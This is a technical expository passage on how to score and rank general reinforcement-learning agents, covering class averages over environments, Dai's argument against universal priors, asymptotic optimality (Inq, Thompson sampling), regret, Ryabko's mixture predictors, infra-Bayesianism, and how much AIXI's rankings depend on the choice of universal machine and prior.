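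Set theory can define the halting oracle, the stronger oracle for the next halting problem, and every other level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so all the corresponding guessing games receive positive weight. But some weights are unknown even in principle. A participant in the later discussion asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. The reply was that the description adds weight to 0 if the hypothesis is true and to 1 if it is false, even if we can never find out which. We can define a score using these weights, but the standard axioms may not determine which of two agents scores higher.

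Even this language cannot describe every device that we can define. Dai's example is a box that correctly outputs whether any given statement of set theory is true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own statements. Otherwise, the language could express "this statement is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not. A set-theoretic description of the box would define truth for set theory, so no such description exists, and the box has weight zero. Dai did not know whether this meant that induction cannot be formalised, that nobody had found the right formalism, or that our intuition is wrong.

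### A distribution that P does not dominate

In 2009, Dai gave a more general argument, based on the Berry paradox. The paradox concerns phrases such as "the smallest number not definable in under ten words", which seems to define that number in nine words. Dai's argument shows that if we can define a probability distribution P over an infinite list of objects, we can also define a distribution P′ that P does not dominate.

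The construction uses numbers that grow extremely quickly. In Knuth's arrow notation, 3^^^1 is 3, 3^^^2 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Dai's distribution is

P′(x) = 1/3^n, if x is the first object on the list with P(x) < 1/(3^^^n)

P′(x) = c · P(x), for every other x

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Such an object exists for every *n*, because only finitely many objects can have a probability above any given threshold. If the same object comes first for several values of *n*, we can use the smallest. The special probabilities 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on add up to at most one half, which leaves enough for the other objects.

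Suppose the objects are the numbers 1, 2, 3, …, and P(x) = 2^(−x). The first number with a probability below 1/3 is 2, which has probability 1/4 under P and 1/3 under P′. The first with a probability below 1/7,625,597,484,987 is 43, which has probability about 10^(−13) under P and 1/9 under P′, almost a trillion times as much. For the next special number, the ratio of P′(x) to P(x) is greater than 3^^^3/27. These ratios have no upper limit, so P does not give every object at least a fixed positive fraction of its probability under P′.

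To apply this to a class average, let the objects be numbered environments and P(x) the weight of environment *x*. Each special environment has a short definition in terms of P, but P gives it almost no weight. So no definable set of weights can dominate all the others, even if the class is countable.

An earlier version of the argument used only the object for *n* = 3 and concluded that P should not assign such a low probability to something with a short description. Some participants objected that the description has to include the definition of P, which may be long. The version with P′ avoids this objection because the definition of P has a fixed length and describing each special object adds only the number *n*, while the object's probability under P falls far faster than 1/3^n.

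The problem remains with a reflective oracle. Its mixture dominates every distribution that machines with the oracle can compute, but it does not dominate its own P′. These machines therefore cannot compute P′, so the class leaves out a distribution that we can define, even though it contains its own best agent.

### Mixing all the levels

We could try to include every level by combining their mixtures. The mixture for ordinary programs might get half the weight, the mixture for programs with a halting oracle a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Every environment that a program can describe using an oracle from any of these levels would then have positive weight.

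But the combined mixture gives weight zero to a game in which the agent must answer halting questions from all the levels in turn. A program with the level-5 oracle cannot run this game, because running it requires the answers to questions from level 6 and above. The same is true of every other level, so none of them contains the game.

We could add another level, with an oracle that answers the questions from all the earlier levels, but programs that use this oracle have their own halting problem, which needs yet another level. We can keep adding levels and combine the longer series into one distribution too. But as long as we can define that distribution, we can use it as P in Dai's construction, which gives a distribution P′ that P does not dominate.

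### Replies to the objection

Demski first replied that the special object in Dai's argument might be ill-defined. Tarski avoided the paradoxes of truth with a hierarchy of languages, in which each language can define truth only for those below it. Demski thought the object had no place in this hierarchy because its definition refers to all the levels. Dai answered that for any particular P, the definition refers only to P, so the object appears at most one level above it. The same is true of P′. Demski accepted that this easily rules out any particular candidate for a universal distribution. His objection still applies to a distribution meant to cover all the levels at once, but such a distribution would not be well defined either.

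Demski also expected any solution to the classic paradoxes to apply to this one, and thought a future solution might still be open to Dai's argument but explain why that is acceptable. He understood Yudkowsky's defence of M as one such explanation. A computer can only approximate a better set of weights, and no computable approximation can strictly dominate M. This is a good reason to use M for prediction, but someone who defines a class average does not have to compute it, and must still decide which environments count.

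Yudkowsky discussed the argument from Tarski's theorem in the comments on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. He first suggested assigning probability zero to a box that decides every statement about the universe. The box would be part of the universe, so someone could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question, and neither answer would be correct. Dai replied that his box decides only the statements of a particular logic, not those about the universe that contains it. A stronger logic can describe both the box and the universe without contradiction. Yudkowsky's argument therefore rules out only boxes that decide every statement about their own universe, which Dai's does not.

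Yudkowsky then tried to describe a similar box within the logic itself. It would label a statement true if the statement held in every set of a chosen set theory. Dai offered a counterexample, the statement that the axioms of this theory are false. If the theory describes the collection of all sets, which is too large to be a set itself, no set satisfies all the axioms. The statement then holds in every set, so Yudkowsky's box labels it true, while Dai's box correctly labels it false. Yudkowsky answered that some sets might satisfy the axioms, and that the result depends on which collection of sets the box refers to. Both said the details were beyond their expertise.

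Yudkowsky made the more general point that, in any set of languages, no language can define truth for all of them. He doubted that this was a flaw in Solomonoff induction. Dai agreed that the problem was wider, but wanted either a method that gives every such box a positive probability or a principle that explains which ones should get zero. Neither of them had one. Every language has this limitation, so it isn't a reason to reject any particular one, but we still need a way to choose among them.

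Another commenter suggested treating a sequence as random if the mixture cannot describe it. M does this with the contrary sequence when its probabilities approach one half, and the log-loss theorem limits its loss. But a class average would lose information if we replaced an uncomputable environment with coin tosses. In the halting game, for example, most small programs either stop quickly or fall into an obvious loop, so an agent that checks for this will be right far more often than one that guesses at random. If coin tosses determined the rewards, both agents would average one half.

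### Environments without a finite description

Set theory, like any other language, has only countably many finite descriptions, so almost all environments have none and receive weight zero. We can add any one of them by choosing an oracle that contains its probabilities, but uncountably many others will still be missing. Wyeth and colleagues note the same limit for the class of all strategies. This class contains its own best responses but has no dominant mixture, so it is usually impossible to define useful weights over it.

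Schmidhuber accepts this restriction and assumes that the history of our universe has a finite description, partly because he prefers simple explanations that we can state. He acknowledges that the related assumption about the universe's probabilities is a strong bias, but sees no physical evidence against it. Observation could not refute the assumption about the history, because every finite record is the beginning of some sequence with a finite description and of uncountably many sequences without one.

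## Guarantees that hold for every environment in a class

Weights based on descriptions leave out almost all uncomputable environments, and equal weights give every policy the same average performance. A guarantee that holds in each environment of the class separately needs no weights, so it treats simple and uncomputable environments alike. But it is hard to find a guarantee that some policies meet and others don't. Hutter (2009) noted in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that AIXI is optimal in some senses, but that a convincing notion of optimality was still lacking.

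A guaranteed minimum value does not distinguish between policies over a large class. Such a class includes an environment where the reward is 0 in every cycle whatever the agent does, so every policy's minimum value is 0. Most proposals therefore compare a policy with other policies in the same environment, and the rest restrict the class.

### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the Two Coins Game, "always guess 0" has value 0.25 with fair coins and 0.01 with coins that land heads 90% of the time. "Always guess 1" has values 0.5 and 0.18, so "always guess 0" is not Pareto optimal in the class of these two games. It becomes Pareto optimal if we add a third game with 10% heads, because its value there is 0.81 and no other policy reaches that.

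Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains the computable environments. Suppose a rival did at least as well as our policy in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history. If the agent then takes our policy's action, it receives a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and otherwise it receives 0 in every later cycle. If the policies first differ in cycle 11 and γ is 0.9, the rewards from that cycle on carry 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the total weight. Our policy therefore beats the rival by about 0.35 in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

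The buddy environment is computable even if the policy is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. Every policy therefore remains Pareto optimal when uncomputable environments are added to the class. Every policy is also Pareto optimal in much smaller classes, because the buddy environments need only finitely many states. Both AIXI and an agent that repeats the same action forever meet the criterion.

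A stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, takes the difference between two policies' performance in each environment, multiplies it by that environment's weight, and adds up the results. A policy meets this standard if and only if it has the highest average over the class, so this version depends on the weights again.

### Learning to act optimally

Another approach lets the agent start badly but requires it to learn. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compared the agent's value from the current cycle onwards with the highest value that any policy could obtain from the same point. Both values count only future rewards, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. Let d(t) be the difference between them in cycle *t*. A policy is

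- strongly asymptotically optimal if d(t) approaches 0 in every environment of the class;
- weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of d(1), …, d(n) approaches 0 in every environment of the class.

Suppose L always gives a reward of 1/2 and R always gives 0. An agent that takes R in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and L in all the others, behaves as weak optimality requires, because its mistakes become rarer. It does not behave as strong optimality requires, because with γ = 0.9, d(t) is at least 0.05 whenever the agent is about to take R, which happens infinitely often.

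Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, if the discounts are computable. Suppose such a policy existed and acted in the environment just described, with γ = 0.9. If it took R three times in a row, its value at the start of that run would be at most 0.36, compared with the best possible 0.5. Since d(t) must approach 0, the policy never takes R three times in a row after some cycle T.

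A second environment is the same except that, after T, the third R in a row and every later R give a reward of 1. The policy receives the same rewards as before, so it takes the same actions and never reaches the new rewards. Its value is at most 0.5, while "always R" has value 0.9² = 0.81, so the difference stays at least 0.31 forever. To be strongly optimal, a deterministic policy has to stop making long experiments, and it then misses anything that only a long experiment would reveal.

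Weak optimality allows the agent to keep experimenting, as long as the experiments take up a shrinking share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments. It usually acts as though the first one consistent with its history were the true one. In cycle *n*, it also has a 1/*n* chance of starting a burst of about log *n* random actions. These bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million cycles.

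The agent never moves past the true environment on its list, so it eventually settles on one entry. Suppose that entry led it to act badly too often. Then infinitely many bursts of random actions would begin at times when a better plan was available. If the plan takes 20 cycles and there are two actions, each burst of at least 20 cycles has about a one in a million chance of carrying it out. One burst eventually does, and the result contradicts the entry, so the agent would have moved on from it. The argument also works if the agent takes its random choices from a fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness.

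This works with the discounts γ^i, under which the agent always looks equally far ahead. When γ is 0.9, about half of the remaining value comes from the next seven cycles. If the discount in cycle *i* is 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) instead, half of the remaining value in cycle *t* comes from the next *t* cycles. An experiment that covers this period lasts as long as the agent has already existed, so by the end it has taken up half of the agent's life so far. Lattimore and Hutter proved that with these discounts, no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.

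They also proved that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal, because a program could run the policy and reward only the actions the policy does not take. They did not know whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal.

### Why randomising helps

Leike and Hutter listed strong optimality as impossible in 2015. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stresses that the impossibility results apply only to deterministic policies. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed a randomised agent that achieves strong optimality in all computable environments, including those with random responses.

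An agent that experiments with probability 1/*t* in cycle *t* does so about 14 times in the first million cycles and never stops completely. But the chance that it will experiment in the near future shrinks to zero. Since its value is an expectation over its own random choices, d(t) can shrink to zero too. A deterministic agent that is about to experiment is certain to do so, so averaging over its choices does not reduce the expected loss.

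Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, uses a mixture of all computable environments to calculate how much it expects to learn from plans of every length. In each cycle it follows an *m*-step plan with a probability proportional to the expected information, up to a limit of 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)). The total information to gain is finite, so these probabilities fall to zero. As they do, Inq's forecasts become accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of cycles. The proof requires that the agent does not become ever more far-sighted, which γ^i satisfies.

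Inq decides again in each cycle whether to continue a plan, so it completes a ten-step plan only if it chooses to continue ten times in a row. The probability of each choice is at most 1/1100, so the chance of completing the plan is less than 1 in 10^30. The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit and provides no useful deadline.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected value of d(t) for this agent approaches 0 in every environment of a countable class. But the agent is not always strongly optimal, because it can keep starting pointless experiments forever, even though they become rare. Each experiment continues until the next draw, and d(t) is well above 0 in the meantime.

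AIXI, which has the highest class average, does not have even the weak guarantee. Laurent Orseau proved that in some environments it eventually stops experimenting, because its current rewards are good enough that it expects to lose more reward than it gains from further experiments. If an action it has abandoned later begins to give a reward of 1 while its usual action gives 1/2, d(t) remains at 1/2 forever. Stopping still maximises the class average, because environments that change in this way have little weight. The two standards therefore rank agents differently.

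Inq and Thompson sampling do not need the environments to be computable. For example, they could use the class of all environments that a program with a halting oracle can describe. But each agent's mixture must give positive weight to the true environment, whichever one that is, so the class must be countable. Thompson sampling works with any positive weights, while Inq's weights must also make the total information finite. The weights affect how long learning takes but not what the agent learns in the limit.

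### What asymptotic optimality leaves out

Both definitions compare the agent with policies that start from the agent's own current history. If the agent has fallen into a trap, no policy can do better from there, so d(t) is 0. In HeavenHell, every policy, even one that will receive 0 reward forever, counts as strongly optimal after its first action. Lattimore and Hutter considered this unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Leike and Hutter pointed out that an agent can even achieve weak optimality by seeking out traps, because acting optimally is easy there.

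Asymptotic optimality can also force an agent into traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves this for an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments. If nothing the agent can do in its actual environment brings near-maximal rewards forever, then with probability 1 every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible once there are no more recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

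The agent has to try everything because, for anything it has not tried recently, there is a computable environment in which trying it now would lead to very high rewards. If each of these experiments has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving a thousand of them is about 0.00004, and it never stops experimenting. It can escape destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

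An alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Its performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Because this guarantee is relative to the mentor rather than the best possible policy, the agent doesn't have to try everything.

### Worst-case regret

An agent's regret after *m* cycles is the expected total reward of the best policy for the environment over those cycles, minus the agent's own. The best policy does not share the agent's mistakes, so regret includes all the reward the agent loses to traps. No policy can guarantee that its regret per cycle falls to zero in every environment of a class that contains both HeavenHell environments.

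To avoid this, one can require that an agent can recover from any mistakes and eventually do almost as well as if it had never made them. Leike (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved a regret bound for Thompson sampling in countable classes under such an assumption, and called the assumption unavoidable. Researchers studying learning agents often assume a stronger property, ergodicity, meaning the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other. Hutter proved that in environments with this property and finitely many states, an agent that maximises its average performance over the class is also strongly optimal if it becomes increasingly far-sighted.

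Even in a class without traps, there may be no single bound that covers all environments. Suppose each environment is a combination lock that pays 0 until the agent enters a certain sequence of Ls and Rs, and pays 1 every cycle after that. There are 1,048,576 sequences of 20 actions, and an agent can enter at most 999,981 of them in a million cycles, even if they overlap. For any deterministic policy, at least one of these locks therefore stays closed for all million cycles, while a policy that knew its sequence would earn 999,981. An agent that tries all sequences in order of length would eventually open every lock, so its regret per cycle falls to zero in each environment. But after any number of cycles, some lock with a longer sequence is still closed.

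We therefore have to say whether a bound may depend on the environment. If it may, a bound is achievable for the locks, but we can't use it to work out how long we must wait in an unknown lock. We could do so with a single bound that held for all the locks, but no policy has a useful bound of that kind.

### Predicting an uncountable class

The learning agents described so far need a countable class. For predictors, a mixture of countably many members is sometimes enough for an uncountable class. The mathematician Daniil Ryabko studied when this is possible for classes of probability distributions over infinite sequences.

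If the class is countable, a mixture that gives every member a positive weight predicts them all, whether or not they are computable. *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* (2009) explains that the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in total variation. This is a strong requirement because it covers all events in the entire future, such as whether another 1 will ever appear.

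No predictor can predict every biased coin in total variation. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) considers, for each θ, the set of sequences in which the share of heads approaches θ. A coin with bias θ produces a sequence in this set with probability 1, and a coin with any other bias does so with probability 0. A predictor that succeeded for every coin would have to give each of these sets a positive probability. But the sets do not overlap and there are uncountably many of them, so they cannot all have positive probability.

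A weaker requirement is that the predictor's extra log loss per symbol, compared with the true distribution, approaches 0 on average. Laplace's rule meets it for every coin with a fixed bias. After *n* tosses with *k* heads, the rule gives heads a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss. The probabilities it gave to the *n* observed tosses multiply to 1/((*n* + 1) · C), where C is the number of sequences of *n* tosses with *k* heads. The true distribution gives all C sequences the same probability, which is therefore at most 1/C. So the total log loss of Laplace's rule exceeds that of the true distribution by at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits, or about 20 bits over a million tosses, even if the coin's bias θ is uncomputable.

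A mixture of countably many coins can do this too. It can give the biases with *d* decimal places a total weight of 2^(−*d*), shared equally among them. If the true bias is an uncomputable number close to one half, some bias with three decimal places differs from it by at most 0.0005. Using that bias adds an expected 0.7 bits of loss over a million tosses, and its weight of about 1/8,000 adds another 13 bits. For longer sequences, biases with more decimal places give a smaller total loss, so the extra loss per toss continues to fall.

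Ryabko proved that if any predictor works for every member of a class, then so does some mixture of countably many members. The result holds for both requirements, and *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) emphasises that it covers every member, not just almost every one. The class can be any set of distributions, computable or not, over sequences from a finite alphabet. The theorem shows that suitable members and weights exist but gives no general method for finding them, and some mixtures that spread their weight over the whole class fail for many of its members.

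The mixture can also predict processes far outside the countable set it combines. In 1988, Boris Ryabko combined predictors, one for each *k*, for processes whose next symbol depends only on the last *k* symbols. The combination predicts every stationary process (one whose probabilities do not change over time), even if the process has unlimited memory.

No predictor works for the class of all sequences, because each one loses at least 1 bit per symbol on the sequence whose next symbol is always the one it gives the lowest probability. Ryabko's theorem assumes that some predictor works for the class, so it does not apply here.

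The theorem also assumes that the truth belongs to the class. Without this assumption, we can still ask for a predictor that does as well as the best member, but every mixture may fail at this even when another predictor succeeds. Suppose the class has one member for each sequence in which a quarter of the symbols are 1s, and that member always gives its sequence's next symbol a probability of 0.57. The member loses 0.81 bits per symbol on its own sequence. A forecaster that always gives 1 a probability of 0.25 also loses 0.81 bits per symbol, and does so on all of these sequences.

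The forecasts of every class member, and of any mixture of them, lie between 0.43 and 0.57. If 1s occur at random a quarter of the time in the true sequence, forecasts in that range lose at least 0.91 bits per symbol. Every mixture is therefore about 0.1 bits per symbol worse than the best member. This cannot happen with a mixture that includes every member of a countable class, because its total extra loss relative to each member is finite, even if the truth lies outside the class.

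### Optimistic agents and compact classes

Some uncountable classes allow a guarantee for agents too. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves that agents that act as though they were in the best environment still consistent with their experience are asymptotically optimal in any finite or compact class.

The simplest case is a finite class of deterministic environments. The agent picks the environment with the highest achievable value and follows the best policy for it. If the rewards arrive as predicted, the agent does at least as well as it could in the true environment, because that environment is also in the class and its highest achievable value is no greater. If they don't, the agent rules out at least one environment. With ten environments, this can happen at most nine times.

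Roughly speaking, a class is compact if it contains all its limits and if, for any tolerance, some finite list of members comes within that tolerance of every member. We can measure the distance between two environments by the largest difference between a policy's values in them after the same history, over all policies and histories. The Two Coins Games with θ from 0 to 1 form a compact class. For fixed guesses, a list of 101 games with θ = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 comes within 0.01 of every game. For policies that learn, we may need a longer list, but it is still finite if γ is fixed. The class is uncountable, and almost all its members are uncomputable.

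The class of all computable environments is not compact. Suppose action L always gives reward 1/2, and in environment *k* action R gives 0 before cycle *k* and 1 from then on. In one more environment, R always gives 0. With γ = 0.9, any two of these environments are at least 0.1 apart, so no finite list of environments comes within 0.05 of them all. In the environment where R always gives 0, an optimistic agent takes R in cycle 1 because R would give 1 in environment 1. After receiving 0, it takes R again in cycle 2 because of environment 2, and it continues this way forever without receiving any reward, although L would give 1/2 in every cycle.

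Optimism therefore works for some uncountable classes but fails for this countable one, in which every environment has a short program or a number that is easy to specify. Even in a compact class, optimism does not protect an agent from traps, because the agent will take a dangerous action if any environment it has not ruled out would give a large enough reward for that action.

### Competing along the actual history

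As we did with M, we can also compare the agent with computable strategies without assuming anything about the environment. HeavenHell shows that no agent can match the rewards every strategy would earn on its own. Poland and Hutter (2005) showed in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* that an agent can meet a weaker standard in any environment, including an uncomputable one that reacts to its actions. Their agent treats every program as an expert that recommends actions. For each program and any chosen margin, the agent's average loss per cycle eventually exceeds the program's by no more than that margin.

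The program's loss here is what it would have lost if it had taken over at the points the agent actually reached. Poland and Hutter give the example of HeavenHell, where one expert always prays and another always curses. After the agent has cursed once, the praying expert would also be in hell, so the agent has no regret. The comparison therefore doesn't penalize irreversible mistakes, and neither does asymptotic optimality.

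The agent sees only the losses of the expert it follows, so it must sometimes try others. In round *t*, it tries an expert at random with probability *t*^(−1/4), favoring shorter programs. If it had a 1/100 chance of trying an expert and loses 0.5, it records a loss of 50 for that expert. When it does not try that expert, it records 0, so the recorded loss averages 0.5, the expert's actual loss. In the remaining rounds, it follows the expert with the lowest recorded loss after adding a penalty for long programs and subtracting a random amount. An adversary cannot predict these random choices, even if it knows the algorithm.

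Randomising is not enough if the benefits of good actions come only later. Poland and Hutter's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose each player loses 0.3 if both cooperate and 0.8 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 1. In any single round, a player loses less by defecting, whatever the opponent does. But against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates loses 0.3 per round, while one who always defects loses 0.8 in every round after the first.

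The agent therefore gives each expert control for a period that grows longer over time. If the opponent has just been defecting, an expert that cooperates for ten rounds loses 1 in the first round and 0.3 in each of the others, an average of 0.37. An expert that defects loses 0.8 on average, or 0.72 if the opponent starts by cooperating. With periods this long, the agent can discover that cooperation is better. Poland and Hutter proved that the agent eventually acts optimally if the environment has states that change by fixed rules and a computable strategy can always reach the ideal course within a fixed number of cycles.

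This guarantee fails if recovery takes longer and longer, as when an agent that is in hell at time *t* can leave only by praying *t* times in a row. Poland and Hutter found that their agent almost certainly ends up in hell forever in this case, because it experiments too often. The agent is also extremely slow. In the version for environments that react, the periods do not reach two cycles until round 65,536 or ten cycles until round 10^16. A 10-bit program does not join the pool of experts until round 2^160. Poland and Hutter considered the bounds irrelevant in practice except for small sets of experts.

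Unlike M and AIXI, the agent becomes fully computable if we limit how long each program may run. It then competes with all strategies that stay within the limit. This does not contradict the result that computable deterministic policies cannot be weakly optimal, because the agent randomises and the strategies it competes with must start from the agent's own history.

### Securing a value against a set of environments

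Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for worlds too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe fully. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of environments. A policy's value under the hypothesis is its lowest value in any environment in the set, so the environments need no weights, and the set can contain uncountably many uncomputable members.

Under the hypothesis that the coins in the Two Coins Game have some fixed bias θ, "always guess 1" has a worst-case value of 0, because it never wins if θ is 0 or 1. Choosing each guess with probability 1/3 gives a value of exactly 1/3 for every θ. A very far-sighted agent can learn the bias and then make the best guess, which guarantees almost 4/9. Its worst cases are θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3, where the best guess wins with probability 4/9. The worst-case value under this hypothesis ranks the three policies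 sensibly, whereas the minimum over all environments is 0 for every policy.

A hypothesis can also describe only part of the world. Suppose L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0 in even-numbered cycles, while the rewards in odd-numbered cycles may follow any rule, computable or not. The set of all such environments has a short description, although almost none of the individual environments do. If γ is 0.9, an agent that takes L in every even cycle gets a value of at least 0.47 in all of them.

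Kosoy and Appel ask whether an agent that considers several hypotheses can learn them. This means that, for each hypothesis, the value the agent secures approaches the best that any policy could secure as γ approaches 1. Suppose a second hypothesis swaps L and R in the even cycles. The agent can take L in cycle 2 and then continue with whichever action the result shows is better. It loses at most 0.09 this way if γ is 0.9 and 0.01 if γ is 0.99, so it can learn both hypotheses. It cannot do so if the two hypotheses are the environments of HeavenHell, because the loss from a wrong first action does not shrink as γ approaches 1.

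Learning from a set is more complicated than learning from a single distribution. The environment that is worst over the whole game may not be the worst from the current cycle on, so an agent that considers only the future could abandon a plan that was best at the start. Kosoy and Appel solve this by attaching a number to each distribution in the set that represents the expected reward from histories that could have occurred but did not.

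The guarantee holds only if the true environment is in the chosen set. The set of all environments certainly contains it, but every policy has a worst-case value of 0 in that set. A smaller set allows a higher worst-case value but may leave out the true environment. The worst-case value also doesn't reflect what the agent earns in more favorable environments. In the example with even and odd cycles, an agent that finds a pattern in the odd cycles has the same worst-case value, 0.47, as one that ignores them.

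## How far the ranking of agents depends on the weights

A class average can rank agents where guarantees for every environment often cannot, but the ranking depends on the weights. Solomonoff's weights make Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, mathematically precise, so they seem the natural choice. They are based on program length, which depends on the universal machine, and *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raises the question of whether this free parameter makes complexity subjective. Changing the machine has a limited effect on predictors but can reverse the ranking of agents.

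### Why predictors are less sensitive than agents

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example of a badly chosen machine. Let *s* be a string of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program for *s* almost certainly has about a million bits. A second machine prints *s* if its program is the single bit 0, and if the program begins with 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, since it can run every ordinary program with one extra bit. But when given random bits, it prints *s* with probability above one half, while the ordinary machine does so with probability about 2^(−1,000,000).

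Over any endless sequence, the total log loss of a predictor based on the second machine is at most 1 bit higher than that of one based on the first. If the sequence begins with *s*, the first predictor's total loss can be up to about a million bits higher than the second's. In general, if each machine can simulate the other with at most *c* extra bits, their predictors' total log losses differ by at most *c*.

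An environment's weight likewise changes by at most a factor of 2^c, but this only loosely limits how much a class average can change. If *c* is 10, the factor is 1,024, so an agent that scores 0.6 on one machine could score as little as 0.0006 on the other. A fixed difference in a predictor's loss matters less as the loss grows, but an agent's score never exceeds 1, so a factor of 1,024 can separate a high score from one near zero. Legg and Hutter conceded in *Universal Intelligence* that a new machine can change how agents compare.

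### Giving one environment half the weight

Hibbard proved that for any computable environment and any ε > 0, there is a machine that gives that environment a weight of one half and all the others together less than ε. On this machine, the program 1 runs the chosen environment. Programs that begin with 1 to *n* zeros followed by a 1 never halt. If a program begins with *n* + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest of it on an ordinary universal machine.

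Every other environment still has a program, but that program is *n* + 1 bits longer than before. If *n* is 10, the other environments have a combined weight below 0.0005. An agent's score is therefore at least half its value in the chosen environment, and exceeds that half by less than 0.0005.

If we choose the Two Coins Game with fair coins, "always guess 1" scores about 0.25 and "always guess 2" about 0.125. With coins that land heads 90% of the time, they score about 0.09 and 0.405, so the ranking reverses. The proof also covers agents whose actions change what happens next.

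We can combine this with the theorem that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose two deterministic policies, A and B, take different actions after some history that both can produce. Then A does better in one computable environment and B in another. If A leads by 0.35 in the first, a machine that gives that environment weight 0.5 and all the others less than 0.1 in total puts A at least 0.075 ahead overall. Another machine puts B ahead. So no ranking of two such policies holds on every universal machine.

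### Finitely many environments determine almost all of the score

Hibbard also notes that, on any machine, all but an arbitrarily small ε of an agent's score comes from finitely many environments. The weights have a finite total of at most 1, so for some N, all the weights after the first N add up to less than ε. Since no value exceeds 1, the remaining environments add less than ε to the score, and the same N works for every agent.

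If the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten environments would determine all but 1/1024 of the score. For the Legg-Hutter weights, no program can calculate, for every ε, a number N such that all environments after the first N together weigh less than ε. Suppose a program could, and let N(k) be its output for ε = 2^(−k). The program and the number *k* would then specify environment number N(k) + 1. Writing down *k* takes at most about 2·log₂ k bits, so this environment's weight would be at least a fixed multiple of 1/k². For large *k* that is far more than 2^(−k), which is a contradiction because all environments after the first N(k) together weigh less than 2^(−k). The convergence of the sum alone therefore does not support Alexander's claim that environments of up to 100 bits determine almost all of the score.

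Hibbard questions whether simpler environments should get more weight. Occam's razor favours short programs in Solomonoff induction, where programs are possible explanations of the data. A class average uses programs to test the agent, and longer programs can be harder tests, which arguably deserve more weight. But infinitely many weights can have a finite sum only if they tend to zero, so no score of this kind can keep giving more weight to longer programs.

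### An environment built from AIXI's actions

AIXI has the highest score on the machine it uses for planning, but can do badly on another. Hibbard describes an environment that stores a table of AIXI's behaviour in the first *n* cycles. In a simple version with two actions, the table lists the *n* actions that AIXI takes if every reward is 0. In each cycle, the reward is 0 for the listed action and 1 for the other. AIXI takes the first listed action and receives 0, so it takes the second and receives 0 again, and so on for all *n* cycles. An agent that always takes the other action receives 1 in each cycle.

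This environment is computable because a program can store *n* actions. If γ is 0.9 and *n* is 50, the later cycles carry about 0.5% of the total weight over time. AIXI's value is then at most about 0.005, and the other agent's is at least 0.994. On a machine that gives this environment half the weight, AIXI scores at most about 0.003 and the other agent scores at least 0.497.

Leike and Hutter constructed an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. For example, they multiply all the old weights by 0.01 and give the remaining 0.99 to this environment. Every environment in the class still has a positive weight, but AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

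If we swap the two outcomes, AIXI scores at least 0.99 instead. The same method works for any deterministic policy, computable or not, so we can bring its score as close to 0 or 1 as we like. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between two first actions would score about one half either way.

### The dogmatic prior

We can also keep the score fixed and change the weights that AIXI uses for planning. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy π and any threshold ε above 0, some weights make AIXI follow π for as long as π's expected future reward stays above ε. These weights, which they call a dogmatic prior, give enough weight to environments where any deviation from π leads to hell, meaning a reward of 0 forever.

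The construction starts with an ordinary mixture ξ and adds an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first action that π would not take, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. The proof has three steps:

- As long as AIXI follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at 1 to ε.
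- Continuing with π has the same expected reward in ν and ξ, and by assumption this is more than ε.
- Departing from π earns 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Since ξ has a share of ε/(1 + ε), departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

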